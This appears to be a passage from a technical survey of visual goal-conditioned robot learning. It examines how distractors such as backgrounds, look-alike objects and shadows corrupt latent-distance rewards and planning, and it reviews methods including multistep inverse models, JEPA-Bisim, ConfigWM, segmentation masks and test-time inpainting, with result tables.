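Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave the idea a formal model. Their example is an agent walking beside a pond. Its camera records its position on the path, but also ducks, ripples and passers-by. They split the state into an endogenous part s, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part ξ, which it can't. The two parts evolve separately:

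P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

Each image must contain enough information to determine both parts. The ducks may move in any pattern, even a regular one, as long as they don't respond to the agent or affect where it can walk.

Bayes' rule then shows why action prediction can ignore the ducks. Let x and x′ be two consecutive images and π(a | s) the probability that the recorded policy chose action a in state s. The probability of each action, given the images, is

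P(a | x, x′) = π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

The factor P(ξ′ | ξ) is the same for every action, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. The best possible action predictor therefore needs only s and s′.

Other objectives lack this cancellation. Efroni and colleagues describe HOMER, a contrastive method that learns to tell real transitions from invented ones. The ducks' positions help it do this, because they must be consistent between consecutive images in a real transition. If the agent can stand in 10 places and the ducks can form 1,000 arrangements, the method may learn 10,000 separate states.

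### What a single step misses

The formula shows that action prediction needs nothing outside s, but it may not need all of s either. An encoder trained on single steps can therefore give two different controllable states the same latent, which Efroni and colleagues call over-abstraction. In the pushing task, the arm's movement between two images taken a moment apart reveals the action wherever the block is, so the encoder can ignore the block's position.

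The block's position becomes useful for predicting actions when the two images are further apart in time. Suppose the block is in the middle of the table in one image and at the right-hand edge ten steps later. The arm must have moved to the block's left side, so the two block positions help to predict the arm's first action.

Predictive Path Elimination, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, predicts whole sequences of actions. It assumes that the same actions almost always lead to the same place.

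1. Start with a set of action sequences that between them reach every known state, and extend each sequence by every possible action.
2. Run the extended sequences many times in random order and record the final image each time.
3. Train a classifier to tell from the final image which sequence produced it.
4. If the classifier gives two sequences nearly the same probability on every image, they lead to the same place, so drop one of them.
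5. Repeat with longer sequences.

If two routes round the pond end at the same bench, the classifier can't distinguish the images they produce, because the ducks behave the same way on both. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of the number of controllable states times the number of actions, and doesn't directly depend on the number of possible duck arrangements. The result is a map of separate states on which a planner could count steps, but it gives no smooth distance between images.

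*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses the same idea in AC-State, a method that predicts an action from two images several steps apart. According to Ivashkov and colleagues, its proof requires finitely many states and actions, a controllable part that changes deterministically, and a recorded policy that explores well. The gap between the images must also extend to the number of steps needed to travel between any two states.

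Action prediction alone wouldn't rule out an encoder that distinguishes between static tablecloths. The method therefore also has to choose the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that predict actions equally well. An encoder that distinguished two cloths in addition to the block's positions would have twice as many outputs as necessary.

The proof doesn't cover continuous control, which most robot arms use. Later work cited by Ivashkov and colleagues found failures even in the setting the proof covers, for example when the controllable states repeat in a cycle. Adding a loss for predicting the next latent restored the guarantee.

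### Distractors that move with the action

The cancellation in the formula fails if the recorded policy depended on the distractor. Suppose an operator pushed left in 90% of the morning's recordings and right in 90% of the afternoon's, with equally many recordings from each. With left as −1 and right as 1, the best guess from the daylight alone is −0.8 in the morning and 0.8 in the afternoon, which reduces the error from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Once the encoder records the arm's movement precisely, the daylight adds nothing, but early in training, or when the view of the arm is blurred, encoding the daylight lowers the loss. Ivashkov and colleagues list such recordings among the limitations of their method. Random actions would remove the correlation, but they would seldom push a block anywhere useful.

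Other distractors respond to the agent itself:

- **Shadows.** The arm's shadow moves whenever the arm does, so it is part of what the agent controls. If the lamp stands elsewhere in the goal photograph, the shadow differs even when the arm and the block are exactly right.
- **A moving camera.** With a camera on the wrist, every action shifts the whole background. The shift of a checked cloth between two images is an excellent record of the action, so the encoder can learn to read the camera's movement from the checks. The ideal predictor would need only the camera's position, but one that learned to find it from familiar cloths may fail on a new one.
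- **People who react.** Somebody who steps back when the arm swings towards them is, in the terms of the theory, partly under the agent's control. An objective that keeps everything controllable will tend to keep that person too.

These examples follow from the objectives. Hansen and Wang found that agents trained on the true reward relied on shadows, which shows that the problem in the first example also occurs in practice.

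### Counting the steps to the goal

Action prediction leaves open how the latents should be spaced. A temporal distance, which Mendonca and colleagues used as their alternative to cosine similarity, fixes this by counting the steps between two images. In their agent, LEXA, a network d takes two image latents from one predicted future, k steps apart, and learns to output

d(z_t, z_{t+k}) ≈ k / H

where H is the length of the predicted future. The reward is the negative of d between the current latent and the goal latent. The estimates depend on how efficiently the policy moves, so they approach the true minimum number of steps as the policy improves.

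Mendonca and colleagues compared this reward with cosine similarity, using the same world model and exploration. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over each set of goal images.

| Task | Cosine reward | Temporal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with several objects | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Two bins and two blocks | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Poses of a two-legged robot | 73.1 | 36.7 |

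The temporal reward did better wherever the robot had to move objects, and cosine similarity did better when the goal was only a body pose. The scenes had no added distractors, so the comparison doesn't show how either reward handles a new background.

Some distractors can directly corrupt a network's estimate of how many steps separate two images. If daylight fades by 0.01 per step during an attempt, a brightness difference of 0.05 means that the images are five steps apart, and the network can estimate this without using the block's position. If the goal photograph was taken in brighter light, the estimated number of steps to the goal then depends on the time of day.

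### Why another background looks unreachable

A network trained only on pairs of images from the same trajectory never learns about images that are very far apart. Mendonca and colleagues therefore added pairs from different trajectories and labelled them with the maximum distance, 1. Without these pairs, learning on the two-bin task was slower. However, if each attempt was recorded with its own tablecloth, the network can fit the extra pairs just by detecting that the tablecloths differ.

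Let H be 20, so that images 5 steps apart have the label 0.25. Suppose that, among pairs whose block and arm positions look 5 steps apart, half come from a single attempt and have the label 0.25, and half come from two different attempts and have the label 1. A network that ignores the cloth can do no better than predict the average, 0.625, with a squared error of 0.14, while one that checks whether the cloths match can predict every label exactly.

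Training therefore favours the network that relies on the cloth. If the goal photograph shows a plain cloth and the robot works on a checked one, the predicted distance is 1 wherever the block is. The reward is −1 whether the task is finished or untouched, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

The network's output is in a sense correct, because the exact scene in the photograph is unreachable when no action can turn a checked cloth into a plain one. The error is treating the whole image as the goal.

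Contrastive reinforcement learning (Eysenbach et al., 2022) has the same problem. It learns to score a state, an action and a goal, using later states from the same attempt as positives and states from other attempts as negatives. As in the earlier example of temporal contrast, the cloth separates positives from negatives almost perfectly. If the cloth in the goal image doesn't match the one in the current scene, every action can receive the same low score.

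*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its temporal distances from all other states, and proves that two goal images of the same underlying state have the same description, whatever the visual noise. But the proof defines the reward on the underlying states, so the agent succeeds when its state matches the goal's state, even if the images differ. A system that has only the current image and the goal image can't compute that reward.

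The theorem also assumes that the noise in each image is drawn afresh given the current state. A cloth that lasts all day breaks this assumption because it carries over from one image to the next. It has to count as part of the underlying state, so a goal on another cloth is a different goal, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The practical method learns a value function V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g) from recordings and passes φ(g) to a separate policy. The reward is −1 at every step until the current observation equals the goal. With a discount of 0.99, a goal 10 steps away has a value of about −9.6, and an unreachable goal has a value of −100. If no recording goes from one cloth to another, the correct value is −100 whenever the goal shows a different cloth from the current observation.

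Park and colleagues tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the goals at evaluation time in three environments. Their representation was more robust than the original goals. Because the noise affected only the goals, the test created a goal mismatch, but it didn't introduce a new background. The policy also took the goal representation as an input instead of receiving a latent distance as its reward. The test used a learning algorithm other than contrastive reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how that method performs under distractors.

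On 13 tasks with numerical states and no added noise, the method averaged 41% success, against 34% for policies given the original goals. On seven image tasks, it did at least as well as those policies on five but scored zero on two button puzzles, where they scored 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced those failures to processing the goal image separately from the current one. According to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), earlier goal-representation methods, including this one, all join the goal representation to the state in the same fixed way, so such scores may partly reflect the policy's design.

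Park and colleagues also tried learning the value as the Euclidean distance ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖, which is closer to a latent-distance reward. This version averaged 38%, while the dot product averaged 42% in the same comparison.

Training can avoid this problem by including pairs of images that are only a few steps apart but show different cloths. A mismatch of cloths would then no longer indicate that two images came from different attempts. To create such pairs, the designer could change the cloth during an attempt, or recolour the goal image separately while keeping the step label, much as Hatch and colleagues altered goal images separately for their policies.

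### JEPA-Bisim and its planning tests

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tested a remedy with latent distance as the planning cost and a background that changed only at test time. They started from DINO-WM, with its frozen DINOv2 encoder, and added a small network that shrinks each of the 196 patches from 384 numbers to 32. Let w be the resulting latent and T the predictor. Training combines two losses:

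L_dyn = ‖T(w_t, a_t) − w_{t+1}‖²

L_bisim = ( ‖w − w′‖ − γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖ )²

The first term is ordinary latent prediction. The second takes latents w and w′ from two recordings, with whatever actions a and a′ were recorded, and trains the distance between w and w′ to match γ times the distance between their predicted successors. A further term prevents collapse. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to minimise ‖ŵ_T − w_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final latent and the goal latent. It looks five steps ahead and replans after every action.

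Bisimulation treats two states as equivalent if they give the same reward and lead to equivalent next states. Two states with the block in the same place should be equivalent even if the cloth under it is plain in one and checked in the other.

Toso and colleagues ran 50 episodes per condition. They changed the background slightly or strongly, with flat colours or gradients, or added coloured dots that moved through the scene without touching anything. In PointMaze they also trained a version of DINO-WM with domain randomization, in which 40% of the training data had altered backgrounds, each fixed for a whole trajectory. On Push-T, both models learned from only 1,000 samples. The table converts their success rates into successes out of 50. The last row gives their summary measure, the average drop in success under the five changes, as a percentage of the model's success without them.

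| Scene at test time | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, with randomization | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 41 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| Slight colour change | 36 | 41 | 40 | 19 | 18 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 41 | 38 | 19 | 18 |
| Large colour change | 28 | 34 | 43 | 7 | 16 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 32 | 39 | 12 | 16 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 41 | 6 | 15 |
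| Mean loss | 21.5% | 7.8% | −3.1% | 47.6% | 7.8% |

JEPA-Bisim's advantage over plain DINO-WM in PointMaze is too large to be chance. Across the five changed scenes, it succeeded 201 times out of 250, and DINO-WM succeeded 157 times. Its advantage over domain randomization, which succeeded 189 times, is less certain, at about 1.3 standard errors. This second difference comes entirely from the two large changes, and Toso and colleagues say that the large gradient was outside the range of the randomized training. JEPA-Bisim's negative loss means only that it averaged about 40 successes in the changed scenes and 39 in the clean one.

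The relative measure also overstates JEPA-Bisim's advantage on Push-T, because JEPA-Bisim started from a lower clean success rate, 0.36 against DINO-WM's 0.48. Across the changed scenes, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 33% of episodes and DINO-WM in 25%, a much smaller gap than the relative drops of 7.8% and 47.6% suggest. DINO-WM was ahead by one episode under the two mild changes, and JEPA-Bisim's gain came under the strong changes and the moving dots.

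Changing the planner affected success as much as most of the backgrounds did. In PointMaze, extending JEPA-Bisim's planning horizon from five steps to 25 raised its success in the unchanged scene from 0.78 to 0.94. Toso and colleagues ran this comparison only for their own model.

They don't say, in the main text or the appendix, whether the goal image had the changed background. Their theorem compares two starting images against one fixed goal latent, which suggests that at least one starting image had a different background from the goal, but it doesn't describe how they rendered the goals. If the goal had the new background, DINO-WM's losses come mainly from unfamiliar images, as in the canvas-colour test of Maes and colleagues. If it had the old one, a distractor gap between the current and goal images adds to those losses. With the moving dots, there would usually be a gap even if the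 goal had the new background, because the dots' positions would rarely match those in a still image.

### What the bisimulation loss keeps

The usual bisimulation distance between two states has a reward term and a term for the future:

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W(z, z′)

Here W is the average distance d between the possible next states of z and those of z′, paired to make that average as small as possible, and γ is a discount below 1. Toso and colleagues drop the reward term, arguing that the future term alone defines a useful equivalence. But without the reward term, nothing in the definition forces any distance above zero.

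1. Suppose the distances are bounded, and let M be the largest of them.
2. An average of distances can't exceed M, so W is at most M.
3. Every distance equals γW, so every distance is at most γM.
4. M is itself one of these distances, so M ≤ γM. With γ below 1, this is possible only if M is 0.

Without a reward term, the only bounded solution gives every pair of states a distance d of zero, even a block on its target and a block at the far edge of the table. Efroni and colleagues noted in 2021 that bisimulation also merges all states when the reward is the same everywhere. The theorem in *JEPA-Bisim* bounds the difference in planning cost between two states by a multiple of d, so when d is zero, an encoder that gives every image the same latent satisfies the bound.

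Training only approximates this solution, so it matters which features the loss penalises most. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the latent records just one feature. If that feature is the cloth, two images with different cloths have a gap of 1 both now and after the next step, so the loss is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001. If the feature is the block's position, let the gap also start at 1, and let each recording's action move its block 0.1 left or right at random. The next gap is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and the average loss is about 0.02. In this example, the loss is about 200 times as large for the block as for the cloth, because the two recordings contain different actions.

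The anti-collapse term must therefore determine much of what information the encoder keeps. Toso and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variation in DINOv2's features mostly reflects the background. Their term requires a minimum variance along the other main directions of the latent but exempts the leading one, so the encoder can reduce background variation without a penalty.

Their illustration supports this reading. They encoded three maze states on three backgrounds each. After 50 epochs with the bisimulation loss and a standard variance term, encodings of the same state still differed by background. After 40 more epochs with the term that exempts the leading direction, the encodings of each state were closer together. The extra training may account for part of the change, and they report no version that drops the bisimulation loss but keeps the smaller latent and the anti-collapse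 term.

Pretrained features also matter to this method. When Toso and colleagues trained its visual encoder from scratch, the method lost 29.4% of its clean success on average, more than plain DINO-WM did, and 61.8% under the large colour change. With features from iBOT, another pretrained network, it lost none on average.

Exempting the leading direction is safe only when that direction encodes the background. In a close-up where one object fills most of the image, the direction of greatest variation could encode the object's position, and the same term would then allow the encoder to discard that position.

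## Masks, object features and task descriptions

Suppose a red block and a blue block move on the table, and the robot has to put the red one in the corner. The arm can push either block, so an encoder trained on actions tends to keep both. Both follow the same physics, so latent prediction can easily encode both. Recolouring the training images changes the blue block's appearance but not its position. The goal photograph shows both blocks, and a misplaced blue block adds as much to the latent distance as a misplaced red one. Somebody has to specify which block matters, by describing it in words or by deleting everything else from the image.

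### Look-alikes that move

Shen and colleagues built a controlled version of this problem from clean recordings of three simulated tasks. They used SAM 3, a segmentation model, to cut the target object out of other recordings and follow it from frame to frame. They then recoloured the cut-out and pasted it into a new recording along its original path, so every distractor moves like a real target. They added distractors one at a time, up to eight, and left the actions, the goal and the target's own path unchanged.

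- **Two-Room.** The agent is a ball, and the distractors are balls of other colours.
- **Push-T.** The distractors are extra T-shaped blocks. Shen and colleagues copied the blocks without their pushers, so these blocks slide about with nothing touching them.
- **OGBench-Cube.** A robot arm moves a cube. Each distractor is a complete scene with an arm of another colour, shown as a tile in a 2 × 2 grid for up to three distractors and a 3 × 3 grid beyond that. The tiles also shrink the real scene, so part of any loss on this task may come from the smaller picture.

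The pasted objects exist only in the image. The agent can neither bump into them nor move them.

### An encoder that takes a text query

Their model, ConfigWM, gives the encoder a short text query such as "red ball" along with the camera image. Each training example combines an image with distractors, a query, and a clean image that shows the queried object without the distractors.

1. A DINOv2 encoder turns the distracted image into a grid of 256 patch latents. It starts from the pretrained weights and continues to train.
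2. Three layers taken from Llama 3.2, a language model, process these patches together with the words of the query and output a new grid.
3. A frozen copy of DINOv2 encodes the clean image without the query.
4. An InfoNCE loss pulls each predicted patch towards the clean patch at the same position and pushes it away from patches of other clean images at that position.

The encoder must use the query to reach a low loss, because the negatives include the clean images paired with the same distracted image under other queries. A scene with eight distractors appears in training with nine queries and nine clean targets. An encoder that ignored the query would output the same grid all nine times, so wherever the nine targets differ, its average loss in picking the right one could not fall below log 9 ≈ 2.20.

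Shen and colleagues then froze this encoder, condensed its output to 192 numbers with a small trainable network, and trained a predictor in the style of LeWM. The planner applies the same query to the camera image and the goal image, and minimizes the usual squared distance between the predicted final latent and the goal latent. In the example runs they show, the goal image has the same level of distraction as the observations. Because the distractors move, an encoder that registers them will still usually produce a distractor gap.

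### Results with one to eight distractors

The table gives success rates in per cent. DINOv2-WM is a control identical to ConfigWM except that it uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder without a query. In the first three result columns, the world model was trained at the same distractor level as the test, and in the last it was trained on clean scenes.

| Task and model | Clean | One distractor | Eight distractors | Trained clean, tested with eight |
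|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, LeWM | 100.0 | 64.0 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Two-Room, DINOv2-WM | 98.0 | 93.3 | 52.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-Room, ConfigWM | 97.3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Push-T, LeWM | 81.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Push-T, DINOv2-WM | 58.7 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Push-T, ConfigWM | 49.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Cube, LeWM | 80.7 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 44.7 |
| Cube, DINOv2-WM | 81.3 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
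| Cube, ConfigWM | 83.3 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept an average of 83.8% of its success rate without distractors, and the baselines kept 42.0%. Both figures include success by chance. A random policy succeeds in about 30% of attempts in Two-Room, 4% in Push-T and 53% in Cube. In Cube, the baselines had already fallen to the random policy's level with one distractor. If we count only success above that level, ConfigWM kept about 95% in Two-Room, 71% in Push-T and 49% in Cube.

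Training on distracted scenes did not reliably improve the baselines. With one distractor in Push-T, LeWM succeeded in 22.0% of attempts after training on clean scenes and 4.0% after training with the distractor. The extra blocks move smoothly and differ between episodes, so they give the encoder additional predictable content to store, as the wood texture did in Karmann and colleagues' experiment. In Two-Room, training with distractors raised DINOv2-WM's success rate with one extra ball from 47.3% to 93.3%, but it reached only 52.7% with eight extra balls.

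Two-Room also tests the action-based training described in the previous section, because only one ball responds to the actions. The model of Terver and colleagues includes an action-prediction term, which should favour that ball. The model succeeded in every attempt without distractors but in 48.0% of attempts with one extra ball, even though it had trained with that distractor.

ConfigWM handles look-alikes better than LeWM but does worse in clean scenes. On clean Push-T, ConfigWM succeeded in 49.3% of attempts and LeWM in 81.3%. When both are trained on clean scenes, adding one look-alike lowers LeWM's success rate to 22.0% and ConfigWM's to 41.3%. LeWM is therefore the better choice for Push-T unless a look-alike appears in more than about 62% of attempts.

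The training data is a bigger drawback. Shen and colleagues trained the encoder on 57 million pairs of distracted and clean images, which they could make because they had pasted in the distractors themselves. ConfigWM also depends on such data more than the "trained clean" column suggests. Only its last layers and predictor trained on clean scenes, while its encoder had already trained on pairs from every distractor level. One encoder trained for all three tasks did about as well as the separate encoders in Two-Room and Push-T, but it averaged 59.5% in Cube, compared with 69.3% for the separate encoder.

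They also tested the latents without a planner. For each of 400 distracted images, they used cosine similarity to look for the matching clean image among 400 candidates. This tests whether distractors move the latent further than a change of scene does. Across six models and eight distractor levels, retrieval accuracy correlated with planning success at 0.89 on average. Two of the six models were versions of ConfigWM, which did best at both retrieval and planning, so the correlation may largely reflect the gap between ConfigWM and the rest.

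Shen and colleagues also had an image-editing model add irrelevant objects to real frames from robot, household and instructional videos, and used the original frames as the clean targets. They then trained a simple readout to find the patches that held an added object. Its average precision, a score that is 1 for a perfect readout, fell from 0.523 with plain DINOv2 features to 0.377 with the query-trained encoder, while the score for task-relevant patches barely changed. The encoder had weakened the distractors in its features but had not removed them. The experiment did not involve a robot or a planner, and it left out the look-alikes that motivated the method, because the editing model was told not to add anything that resembled the target object.

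### When the query is wrong

Shen and colleagues next changed the query, for example from "red ball" to "blue ball", and kept the images, model and planner fixed. Averaged over the three tasks and all levels from one to eight distractors, the success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the random policy's 29.1%. It fell from 96.6% to 34.6% on Two-Room, from 39.2% to 10.4% on Push-T, and from 67.5% to 49.9% on Cube.

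The result is near random because every candidate plan has nearly the same planning cost. With the wrong query, the latent mainly encodes the blue ball, which no action can move because it exists only in the image. Every plan therefore ends with the blue ball in the same place, and small prediction errors determine the ranking.

On a real table, a wrong query could cause a different kind of failure, because the arm can also push the blue block. The planner would move the blue block to its place in the goal photograph and leave the red one where it was. The cost would fall towards zero, as it does after a success, so monitoring only the cost would not reveal the mistake.

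A correct query can still be ambiguous. In these tests, every object had its own colour and the query named that colour. A scene with two red blocks would need a query that mentions position or some other property, and the encoder was not trained on such queries.

### Segmenting objects before measuring the distance

A segmentation mask removes irrelevant pixels before the image reaches the encoder. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) uses one to compute a latent-distance reward from objects alone, without having to identify them.

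1. Record 2,000 images of the robot moving at random in a scene without objects, and fit a statistical model of each background pixel.
2. Treat the pixels that depart from this background as the robot, and train a network to mark them.
3. Put objects on the table. In each new image, remove the background and then the robot, which leaves the objects.
4. Train a VAE on the segmented images and reward the agent with −‖z − z_g‖², where z and z_g are the latents of the segmented camera image and the segmented goal image.

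The policy still receives the latent of the whole camera image because it needs the arm's position to act, but the reward no longer depends on the arm's pose.

Wang and colleagues compared ROLL with Skew-Fit, which computes its reward from a VAE of the whole image, on five simulated tasks. Three involved pushing a puck, two of them between hurdles, and the other two were opening a door and picking up a ball. ROLL learned faster and finished closer to the goal on every task except door opening, where their final results were similar. In the hurdle tasks, Skew-Fit's policy moved the arm to its pose in the goal image and ignored the puck. On all five tasks, ROLL's object latents tracked the true distance to the goal more closely than Skew-Fit's whole-image latents.

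The goal images came from the same simulated scenes, so the experiments do not test a changed background. The distractor was the arm, whose pose in the goal image did not matter for the task. In 2026, Sakib and colleagues measured DINOv2 features and showed that the distraction this 2020 work removed is still a problem for much stronger encoders.

ROLL's mask relies on a background that does not change. If the background model learned from a plain cloth, a checked cloth falls outside the range it learned, so the mask would keep the checked cloth as an object. In the earlier example, a misplaced block changed 8 patches and a new cloth changed 120. Even if the mask wrongly kept only 5% of the cloth, 6 changed patches would remain, and the cloth would still add three quarters as much to the squared distance as the block does. The mask also keeps every loose object, so the blue block stays in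 the image along with the red one.

Segmentation causes a different problem when the arm hides the puck, because the segmented image is then empty and its latent contains no information about the puck's position. ROLL therefore passes the latents through a recurrent network, which combines the current latent with earlier ones. During training, Wang and colleagues deleted parts of the object from one frame and penalised any change this caused in the network's output. In a test that removed 85% of the puck's pixels from a frame, the estimated position was off by about 1 cm on average, compared with 2.2 cm without the penalty and 3.1 cm without the recurrent network.

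If the arm covers the block in the goal photograph, segmentation returns an empty goal image. The agent can then earn the highest reward by hiding the block behind its arm.

### Separating objects into slots

Object-slot encoders go further than ROLL's mask by dividing an image into several vectors, ideally one per object. A program could then compare only the red block's slot with its counterpart in the goal image. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) tests such features with distracting backgrounds, but it measures how well a policy imitates recorded behaviour. A policy can learn which slots to use, as it can with any latent, so the results do not show that distances between slots would make a good reward.

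A slot distance also needs a rule for pairing slots across the two images. In the earlier example of the red and blue blocks that swapped places, pairing slots by nearest position would match red with blue and give a distance of zero. The pairing has to use colour or a task description, so separating the objects does not by itself identify the target.

### Comparing pixels and features on altered backgrounds

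A study of robot replanning offers a small comparison of segmented and unsegmented distances. Ko, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling*, plan by generating short videos of the robot completing a task. After a failure, their system generates new candidate videos and carries out the one that differs most from its nearest failed plan:

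v* = argmax_i min_F K(v_i, F)

where v_i is a candidate, F a failed plan and K a distance. The formula contains no goal image, so the experiment tests whether a distance can recognise a repeated mistake.

Ko and colleagues randomly altered the backgrounds of two simulated tasks. In SlideBrick, the robot pushes a brick up a slope of unknown friction to a height from which it should slide back and stop on a marked band. In OpenBox, the lid either lifts or slides, and the robot cannot tell which from its appearance. The table gives the average number of new plans before success, so lower is better.

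| Distance K | SlideBrick | OpenBox |
|---|---|---|
| None, no rejection | 6.09 | 1.91 |
| Pixels | 4.89 | 1.79 |
| DINOv2 features | 5.56 | 1.65 |
| Pixels after segmentation | 4.53 | 1.65 |
| DINOv2 features after segmentation | 5.54 | 1.65 |

DINOv2 features did better than pixels in OpenBox and worse in SlideBrick. Ko and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 discards fine spatial detail, which matters in SlideBrick because the right and wrong plans differ only in how far the brick travels up the slope. Lifting a lid and sliding it look quite different, so coarse features are enough in OpenBox. Segmentation improved the pixel distance on both tasks but hardly changed the feature distance.

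The differences are small, and the table has no error estimates. In the clean versions of these tasks, the averages had standard errors of 0.26 for SlideBrick and 0.10 for OpenBox. If the altered scenes were similarly noisy, the 0.14 gap between pixels and DINOv2 in OpenBox could easily be chance, and the 0.67 gap in SlideBrick would be about 1.8 standard errors of the difference.

### Masks learned from reward

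Grooten and colleagues' Masker is a network that dims pixels by multiplying each one by a number between 0 and 1. It learns from the value function's error, without segmentation labels. Dimming a pixel that matters raises this error, while dimming an irrelevant pixel that changes with each augmentation lowers it, because those changes make the value harder to predict.

They also tested the method on a physical arm that had to bring the camera at its tip close to a red dot on a monitor. The agents trained with a plain screen, then had to reach the dot while videos played behind it. The table shows the average reward per step near the end of an episode, when the arm should have reached the dot.

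| Method | Plain screen | Video on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| With the Masker | 1.95 | 0.74 |

The Masker gave the best results in both conditions, but even with it the agent lost more than 60% of its reward when the videos played. The task used no goal image. A fixed rule computed the reward by counting red pixels, giving more weight to those nearer the centre of the view. This rule is a hand-made mask, but red areas in a video would also raise the reward.

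A mask of this kind could not learn from a latent-distance reward alone. A mask trained to reduce the distance between the camera image and the goal image could black out both, which would make the two latents identical and the distance zero wherever the block was. If it instead learned from the error of a value function trained on that distance, it would keep the tablecloth visible whenever the cloth affected the reward.

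### Removing distractors when the robot is running

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, remove unfamiliar objects from the camera image at test time and leave the world model unchanged. They trained DINO-WM on 500 recordings of a robot arm in a toy kitchen, where the task was to move a green pepper to a pan. They then added objects absent from the recordings, such as a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker. In the predicted images, these objects warped or vanished within a few steps, and the method uses this failure to find them.

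1. The world model predicts the outcome of a familiar sequence of actions.
2. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the first predicted frame with the fifth and lists the objects that have disappeared or become distorted.
3. A segmentation model outlines those objects, and an inpainting model fills in the scene behind them.
4. The world model predicts the candidate plans again from the cleaned image.
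5. The program pastes the removed objects back into the predicted frames, using estimated depth to decide what covers what.
6. A vision-language model rejects plans that would hit something and picks the one that best fits the instruction.

Step 5 matters because an object irrelevant to the goal can still be in the way. In one example, plain DINO-WM's prediction erased an obstacle, and the vision-language model then accepted a plan that would have hit it.

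Each method had ten attempts on the physical robot. Plain DINO-WM succeeded in two and collided in four, while the version with distractor removal succeeded in seven and collided in one. A third method, which rejected predictions too far from the training data, never succeeded. With so few attempts, the difference between seven and two successes has a p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test.

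The unfamiliar distractors also worsened the predictions for the robot and the pepper. Chen and colleagues painted the distractors out of both the predicted and the true frames and compared what remained, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Removing the distractors before prediction raised the score from 0.63 to 0.79. In a planner that uses latent distance, these prediction errors would distort the cost even if the distance itself ignored the distractors.

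This experiment used no goal image and did not measure latent distance. A designer could adapt the method by removing the same objects from the camera image and the goal photograph before encoding them, which would reduce the difference that distractors create between the two. A separate collision check would still have to include the removed objects.

The detection step finds objects that the world model predicts badly, so it would probably miss a second green pepper, which the model predicts as well as the first. Chen and colleagues designed the method for static distractors and describe moving ones as a largely open problem. The method could also remove the target. In one of their examples, the distractors caused DINO-WM to erase the pepper from its predictions, and the vision-language model looks for objects that disappear. If it listed the pepper as a distractor, the inpainting model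 would paint over the object that the robot had to pick up.
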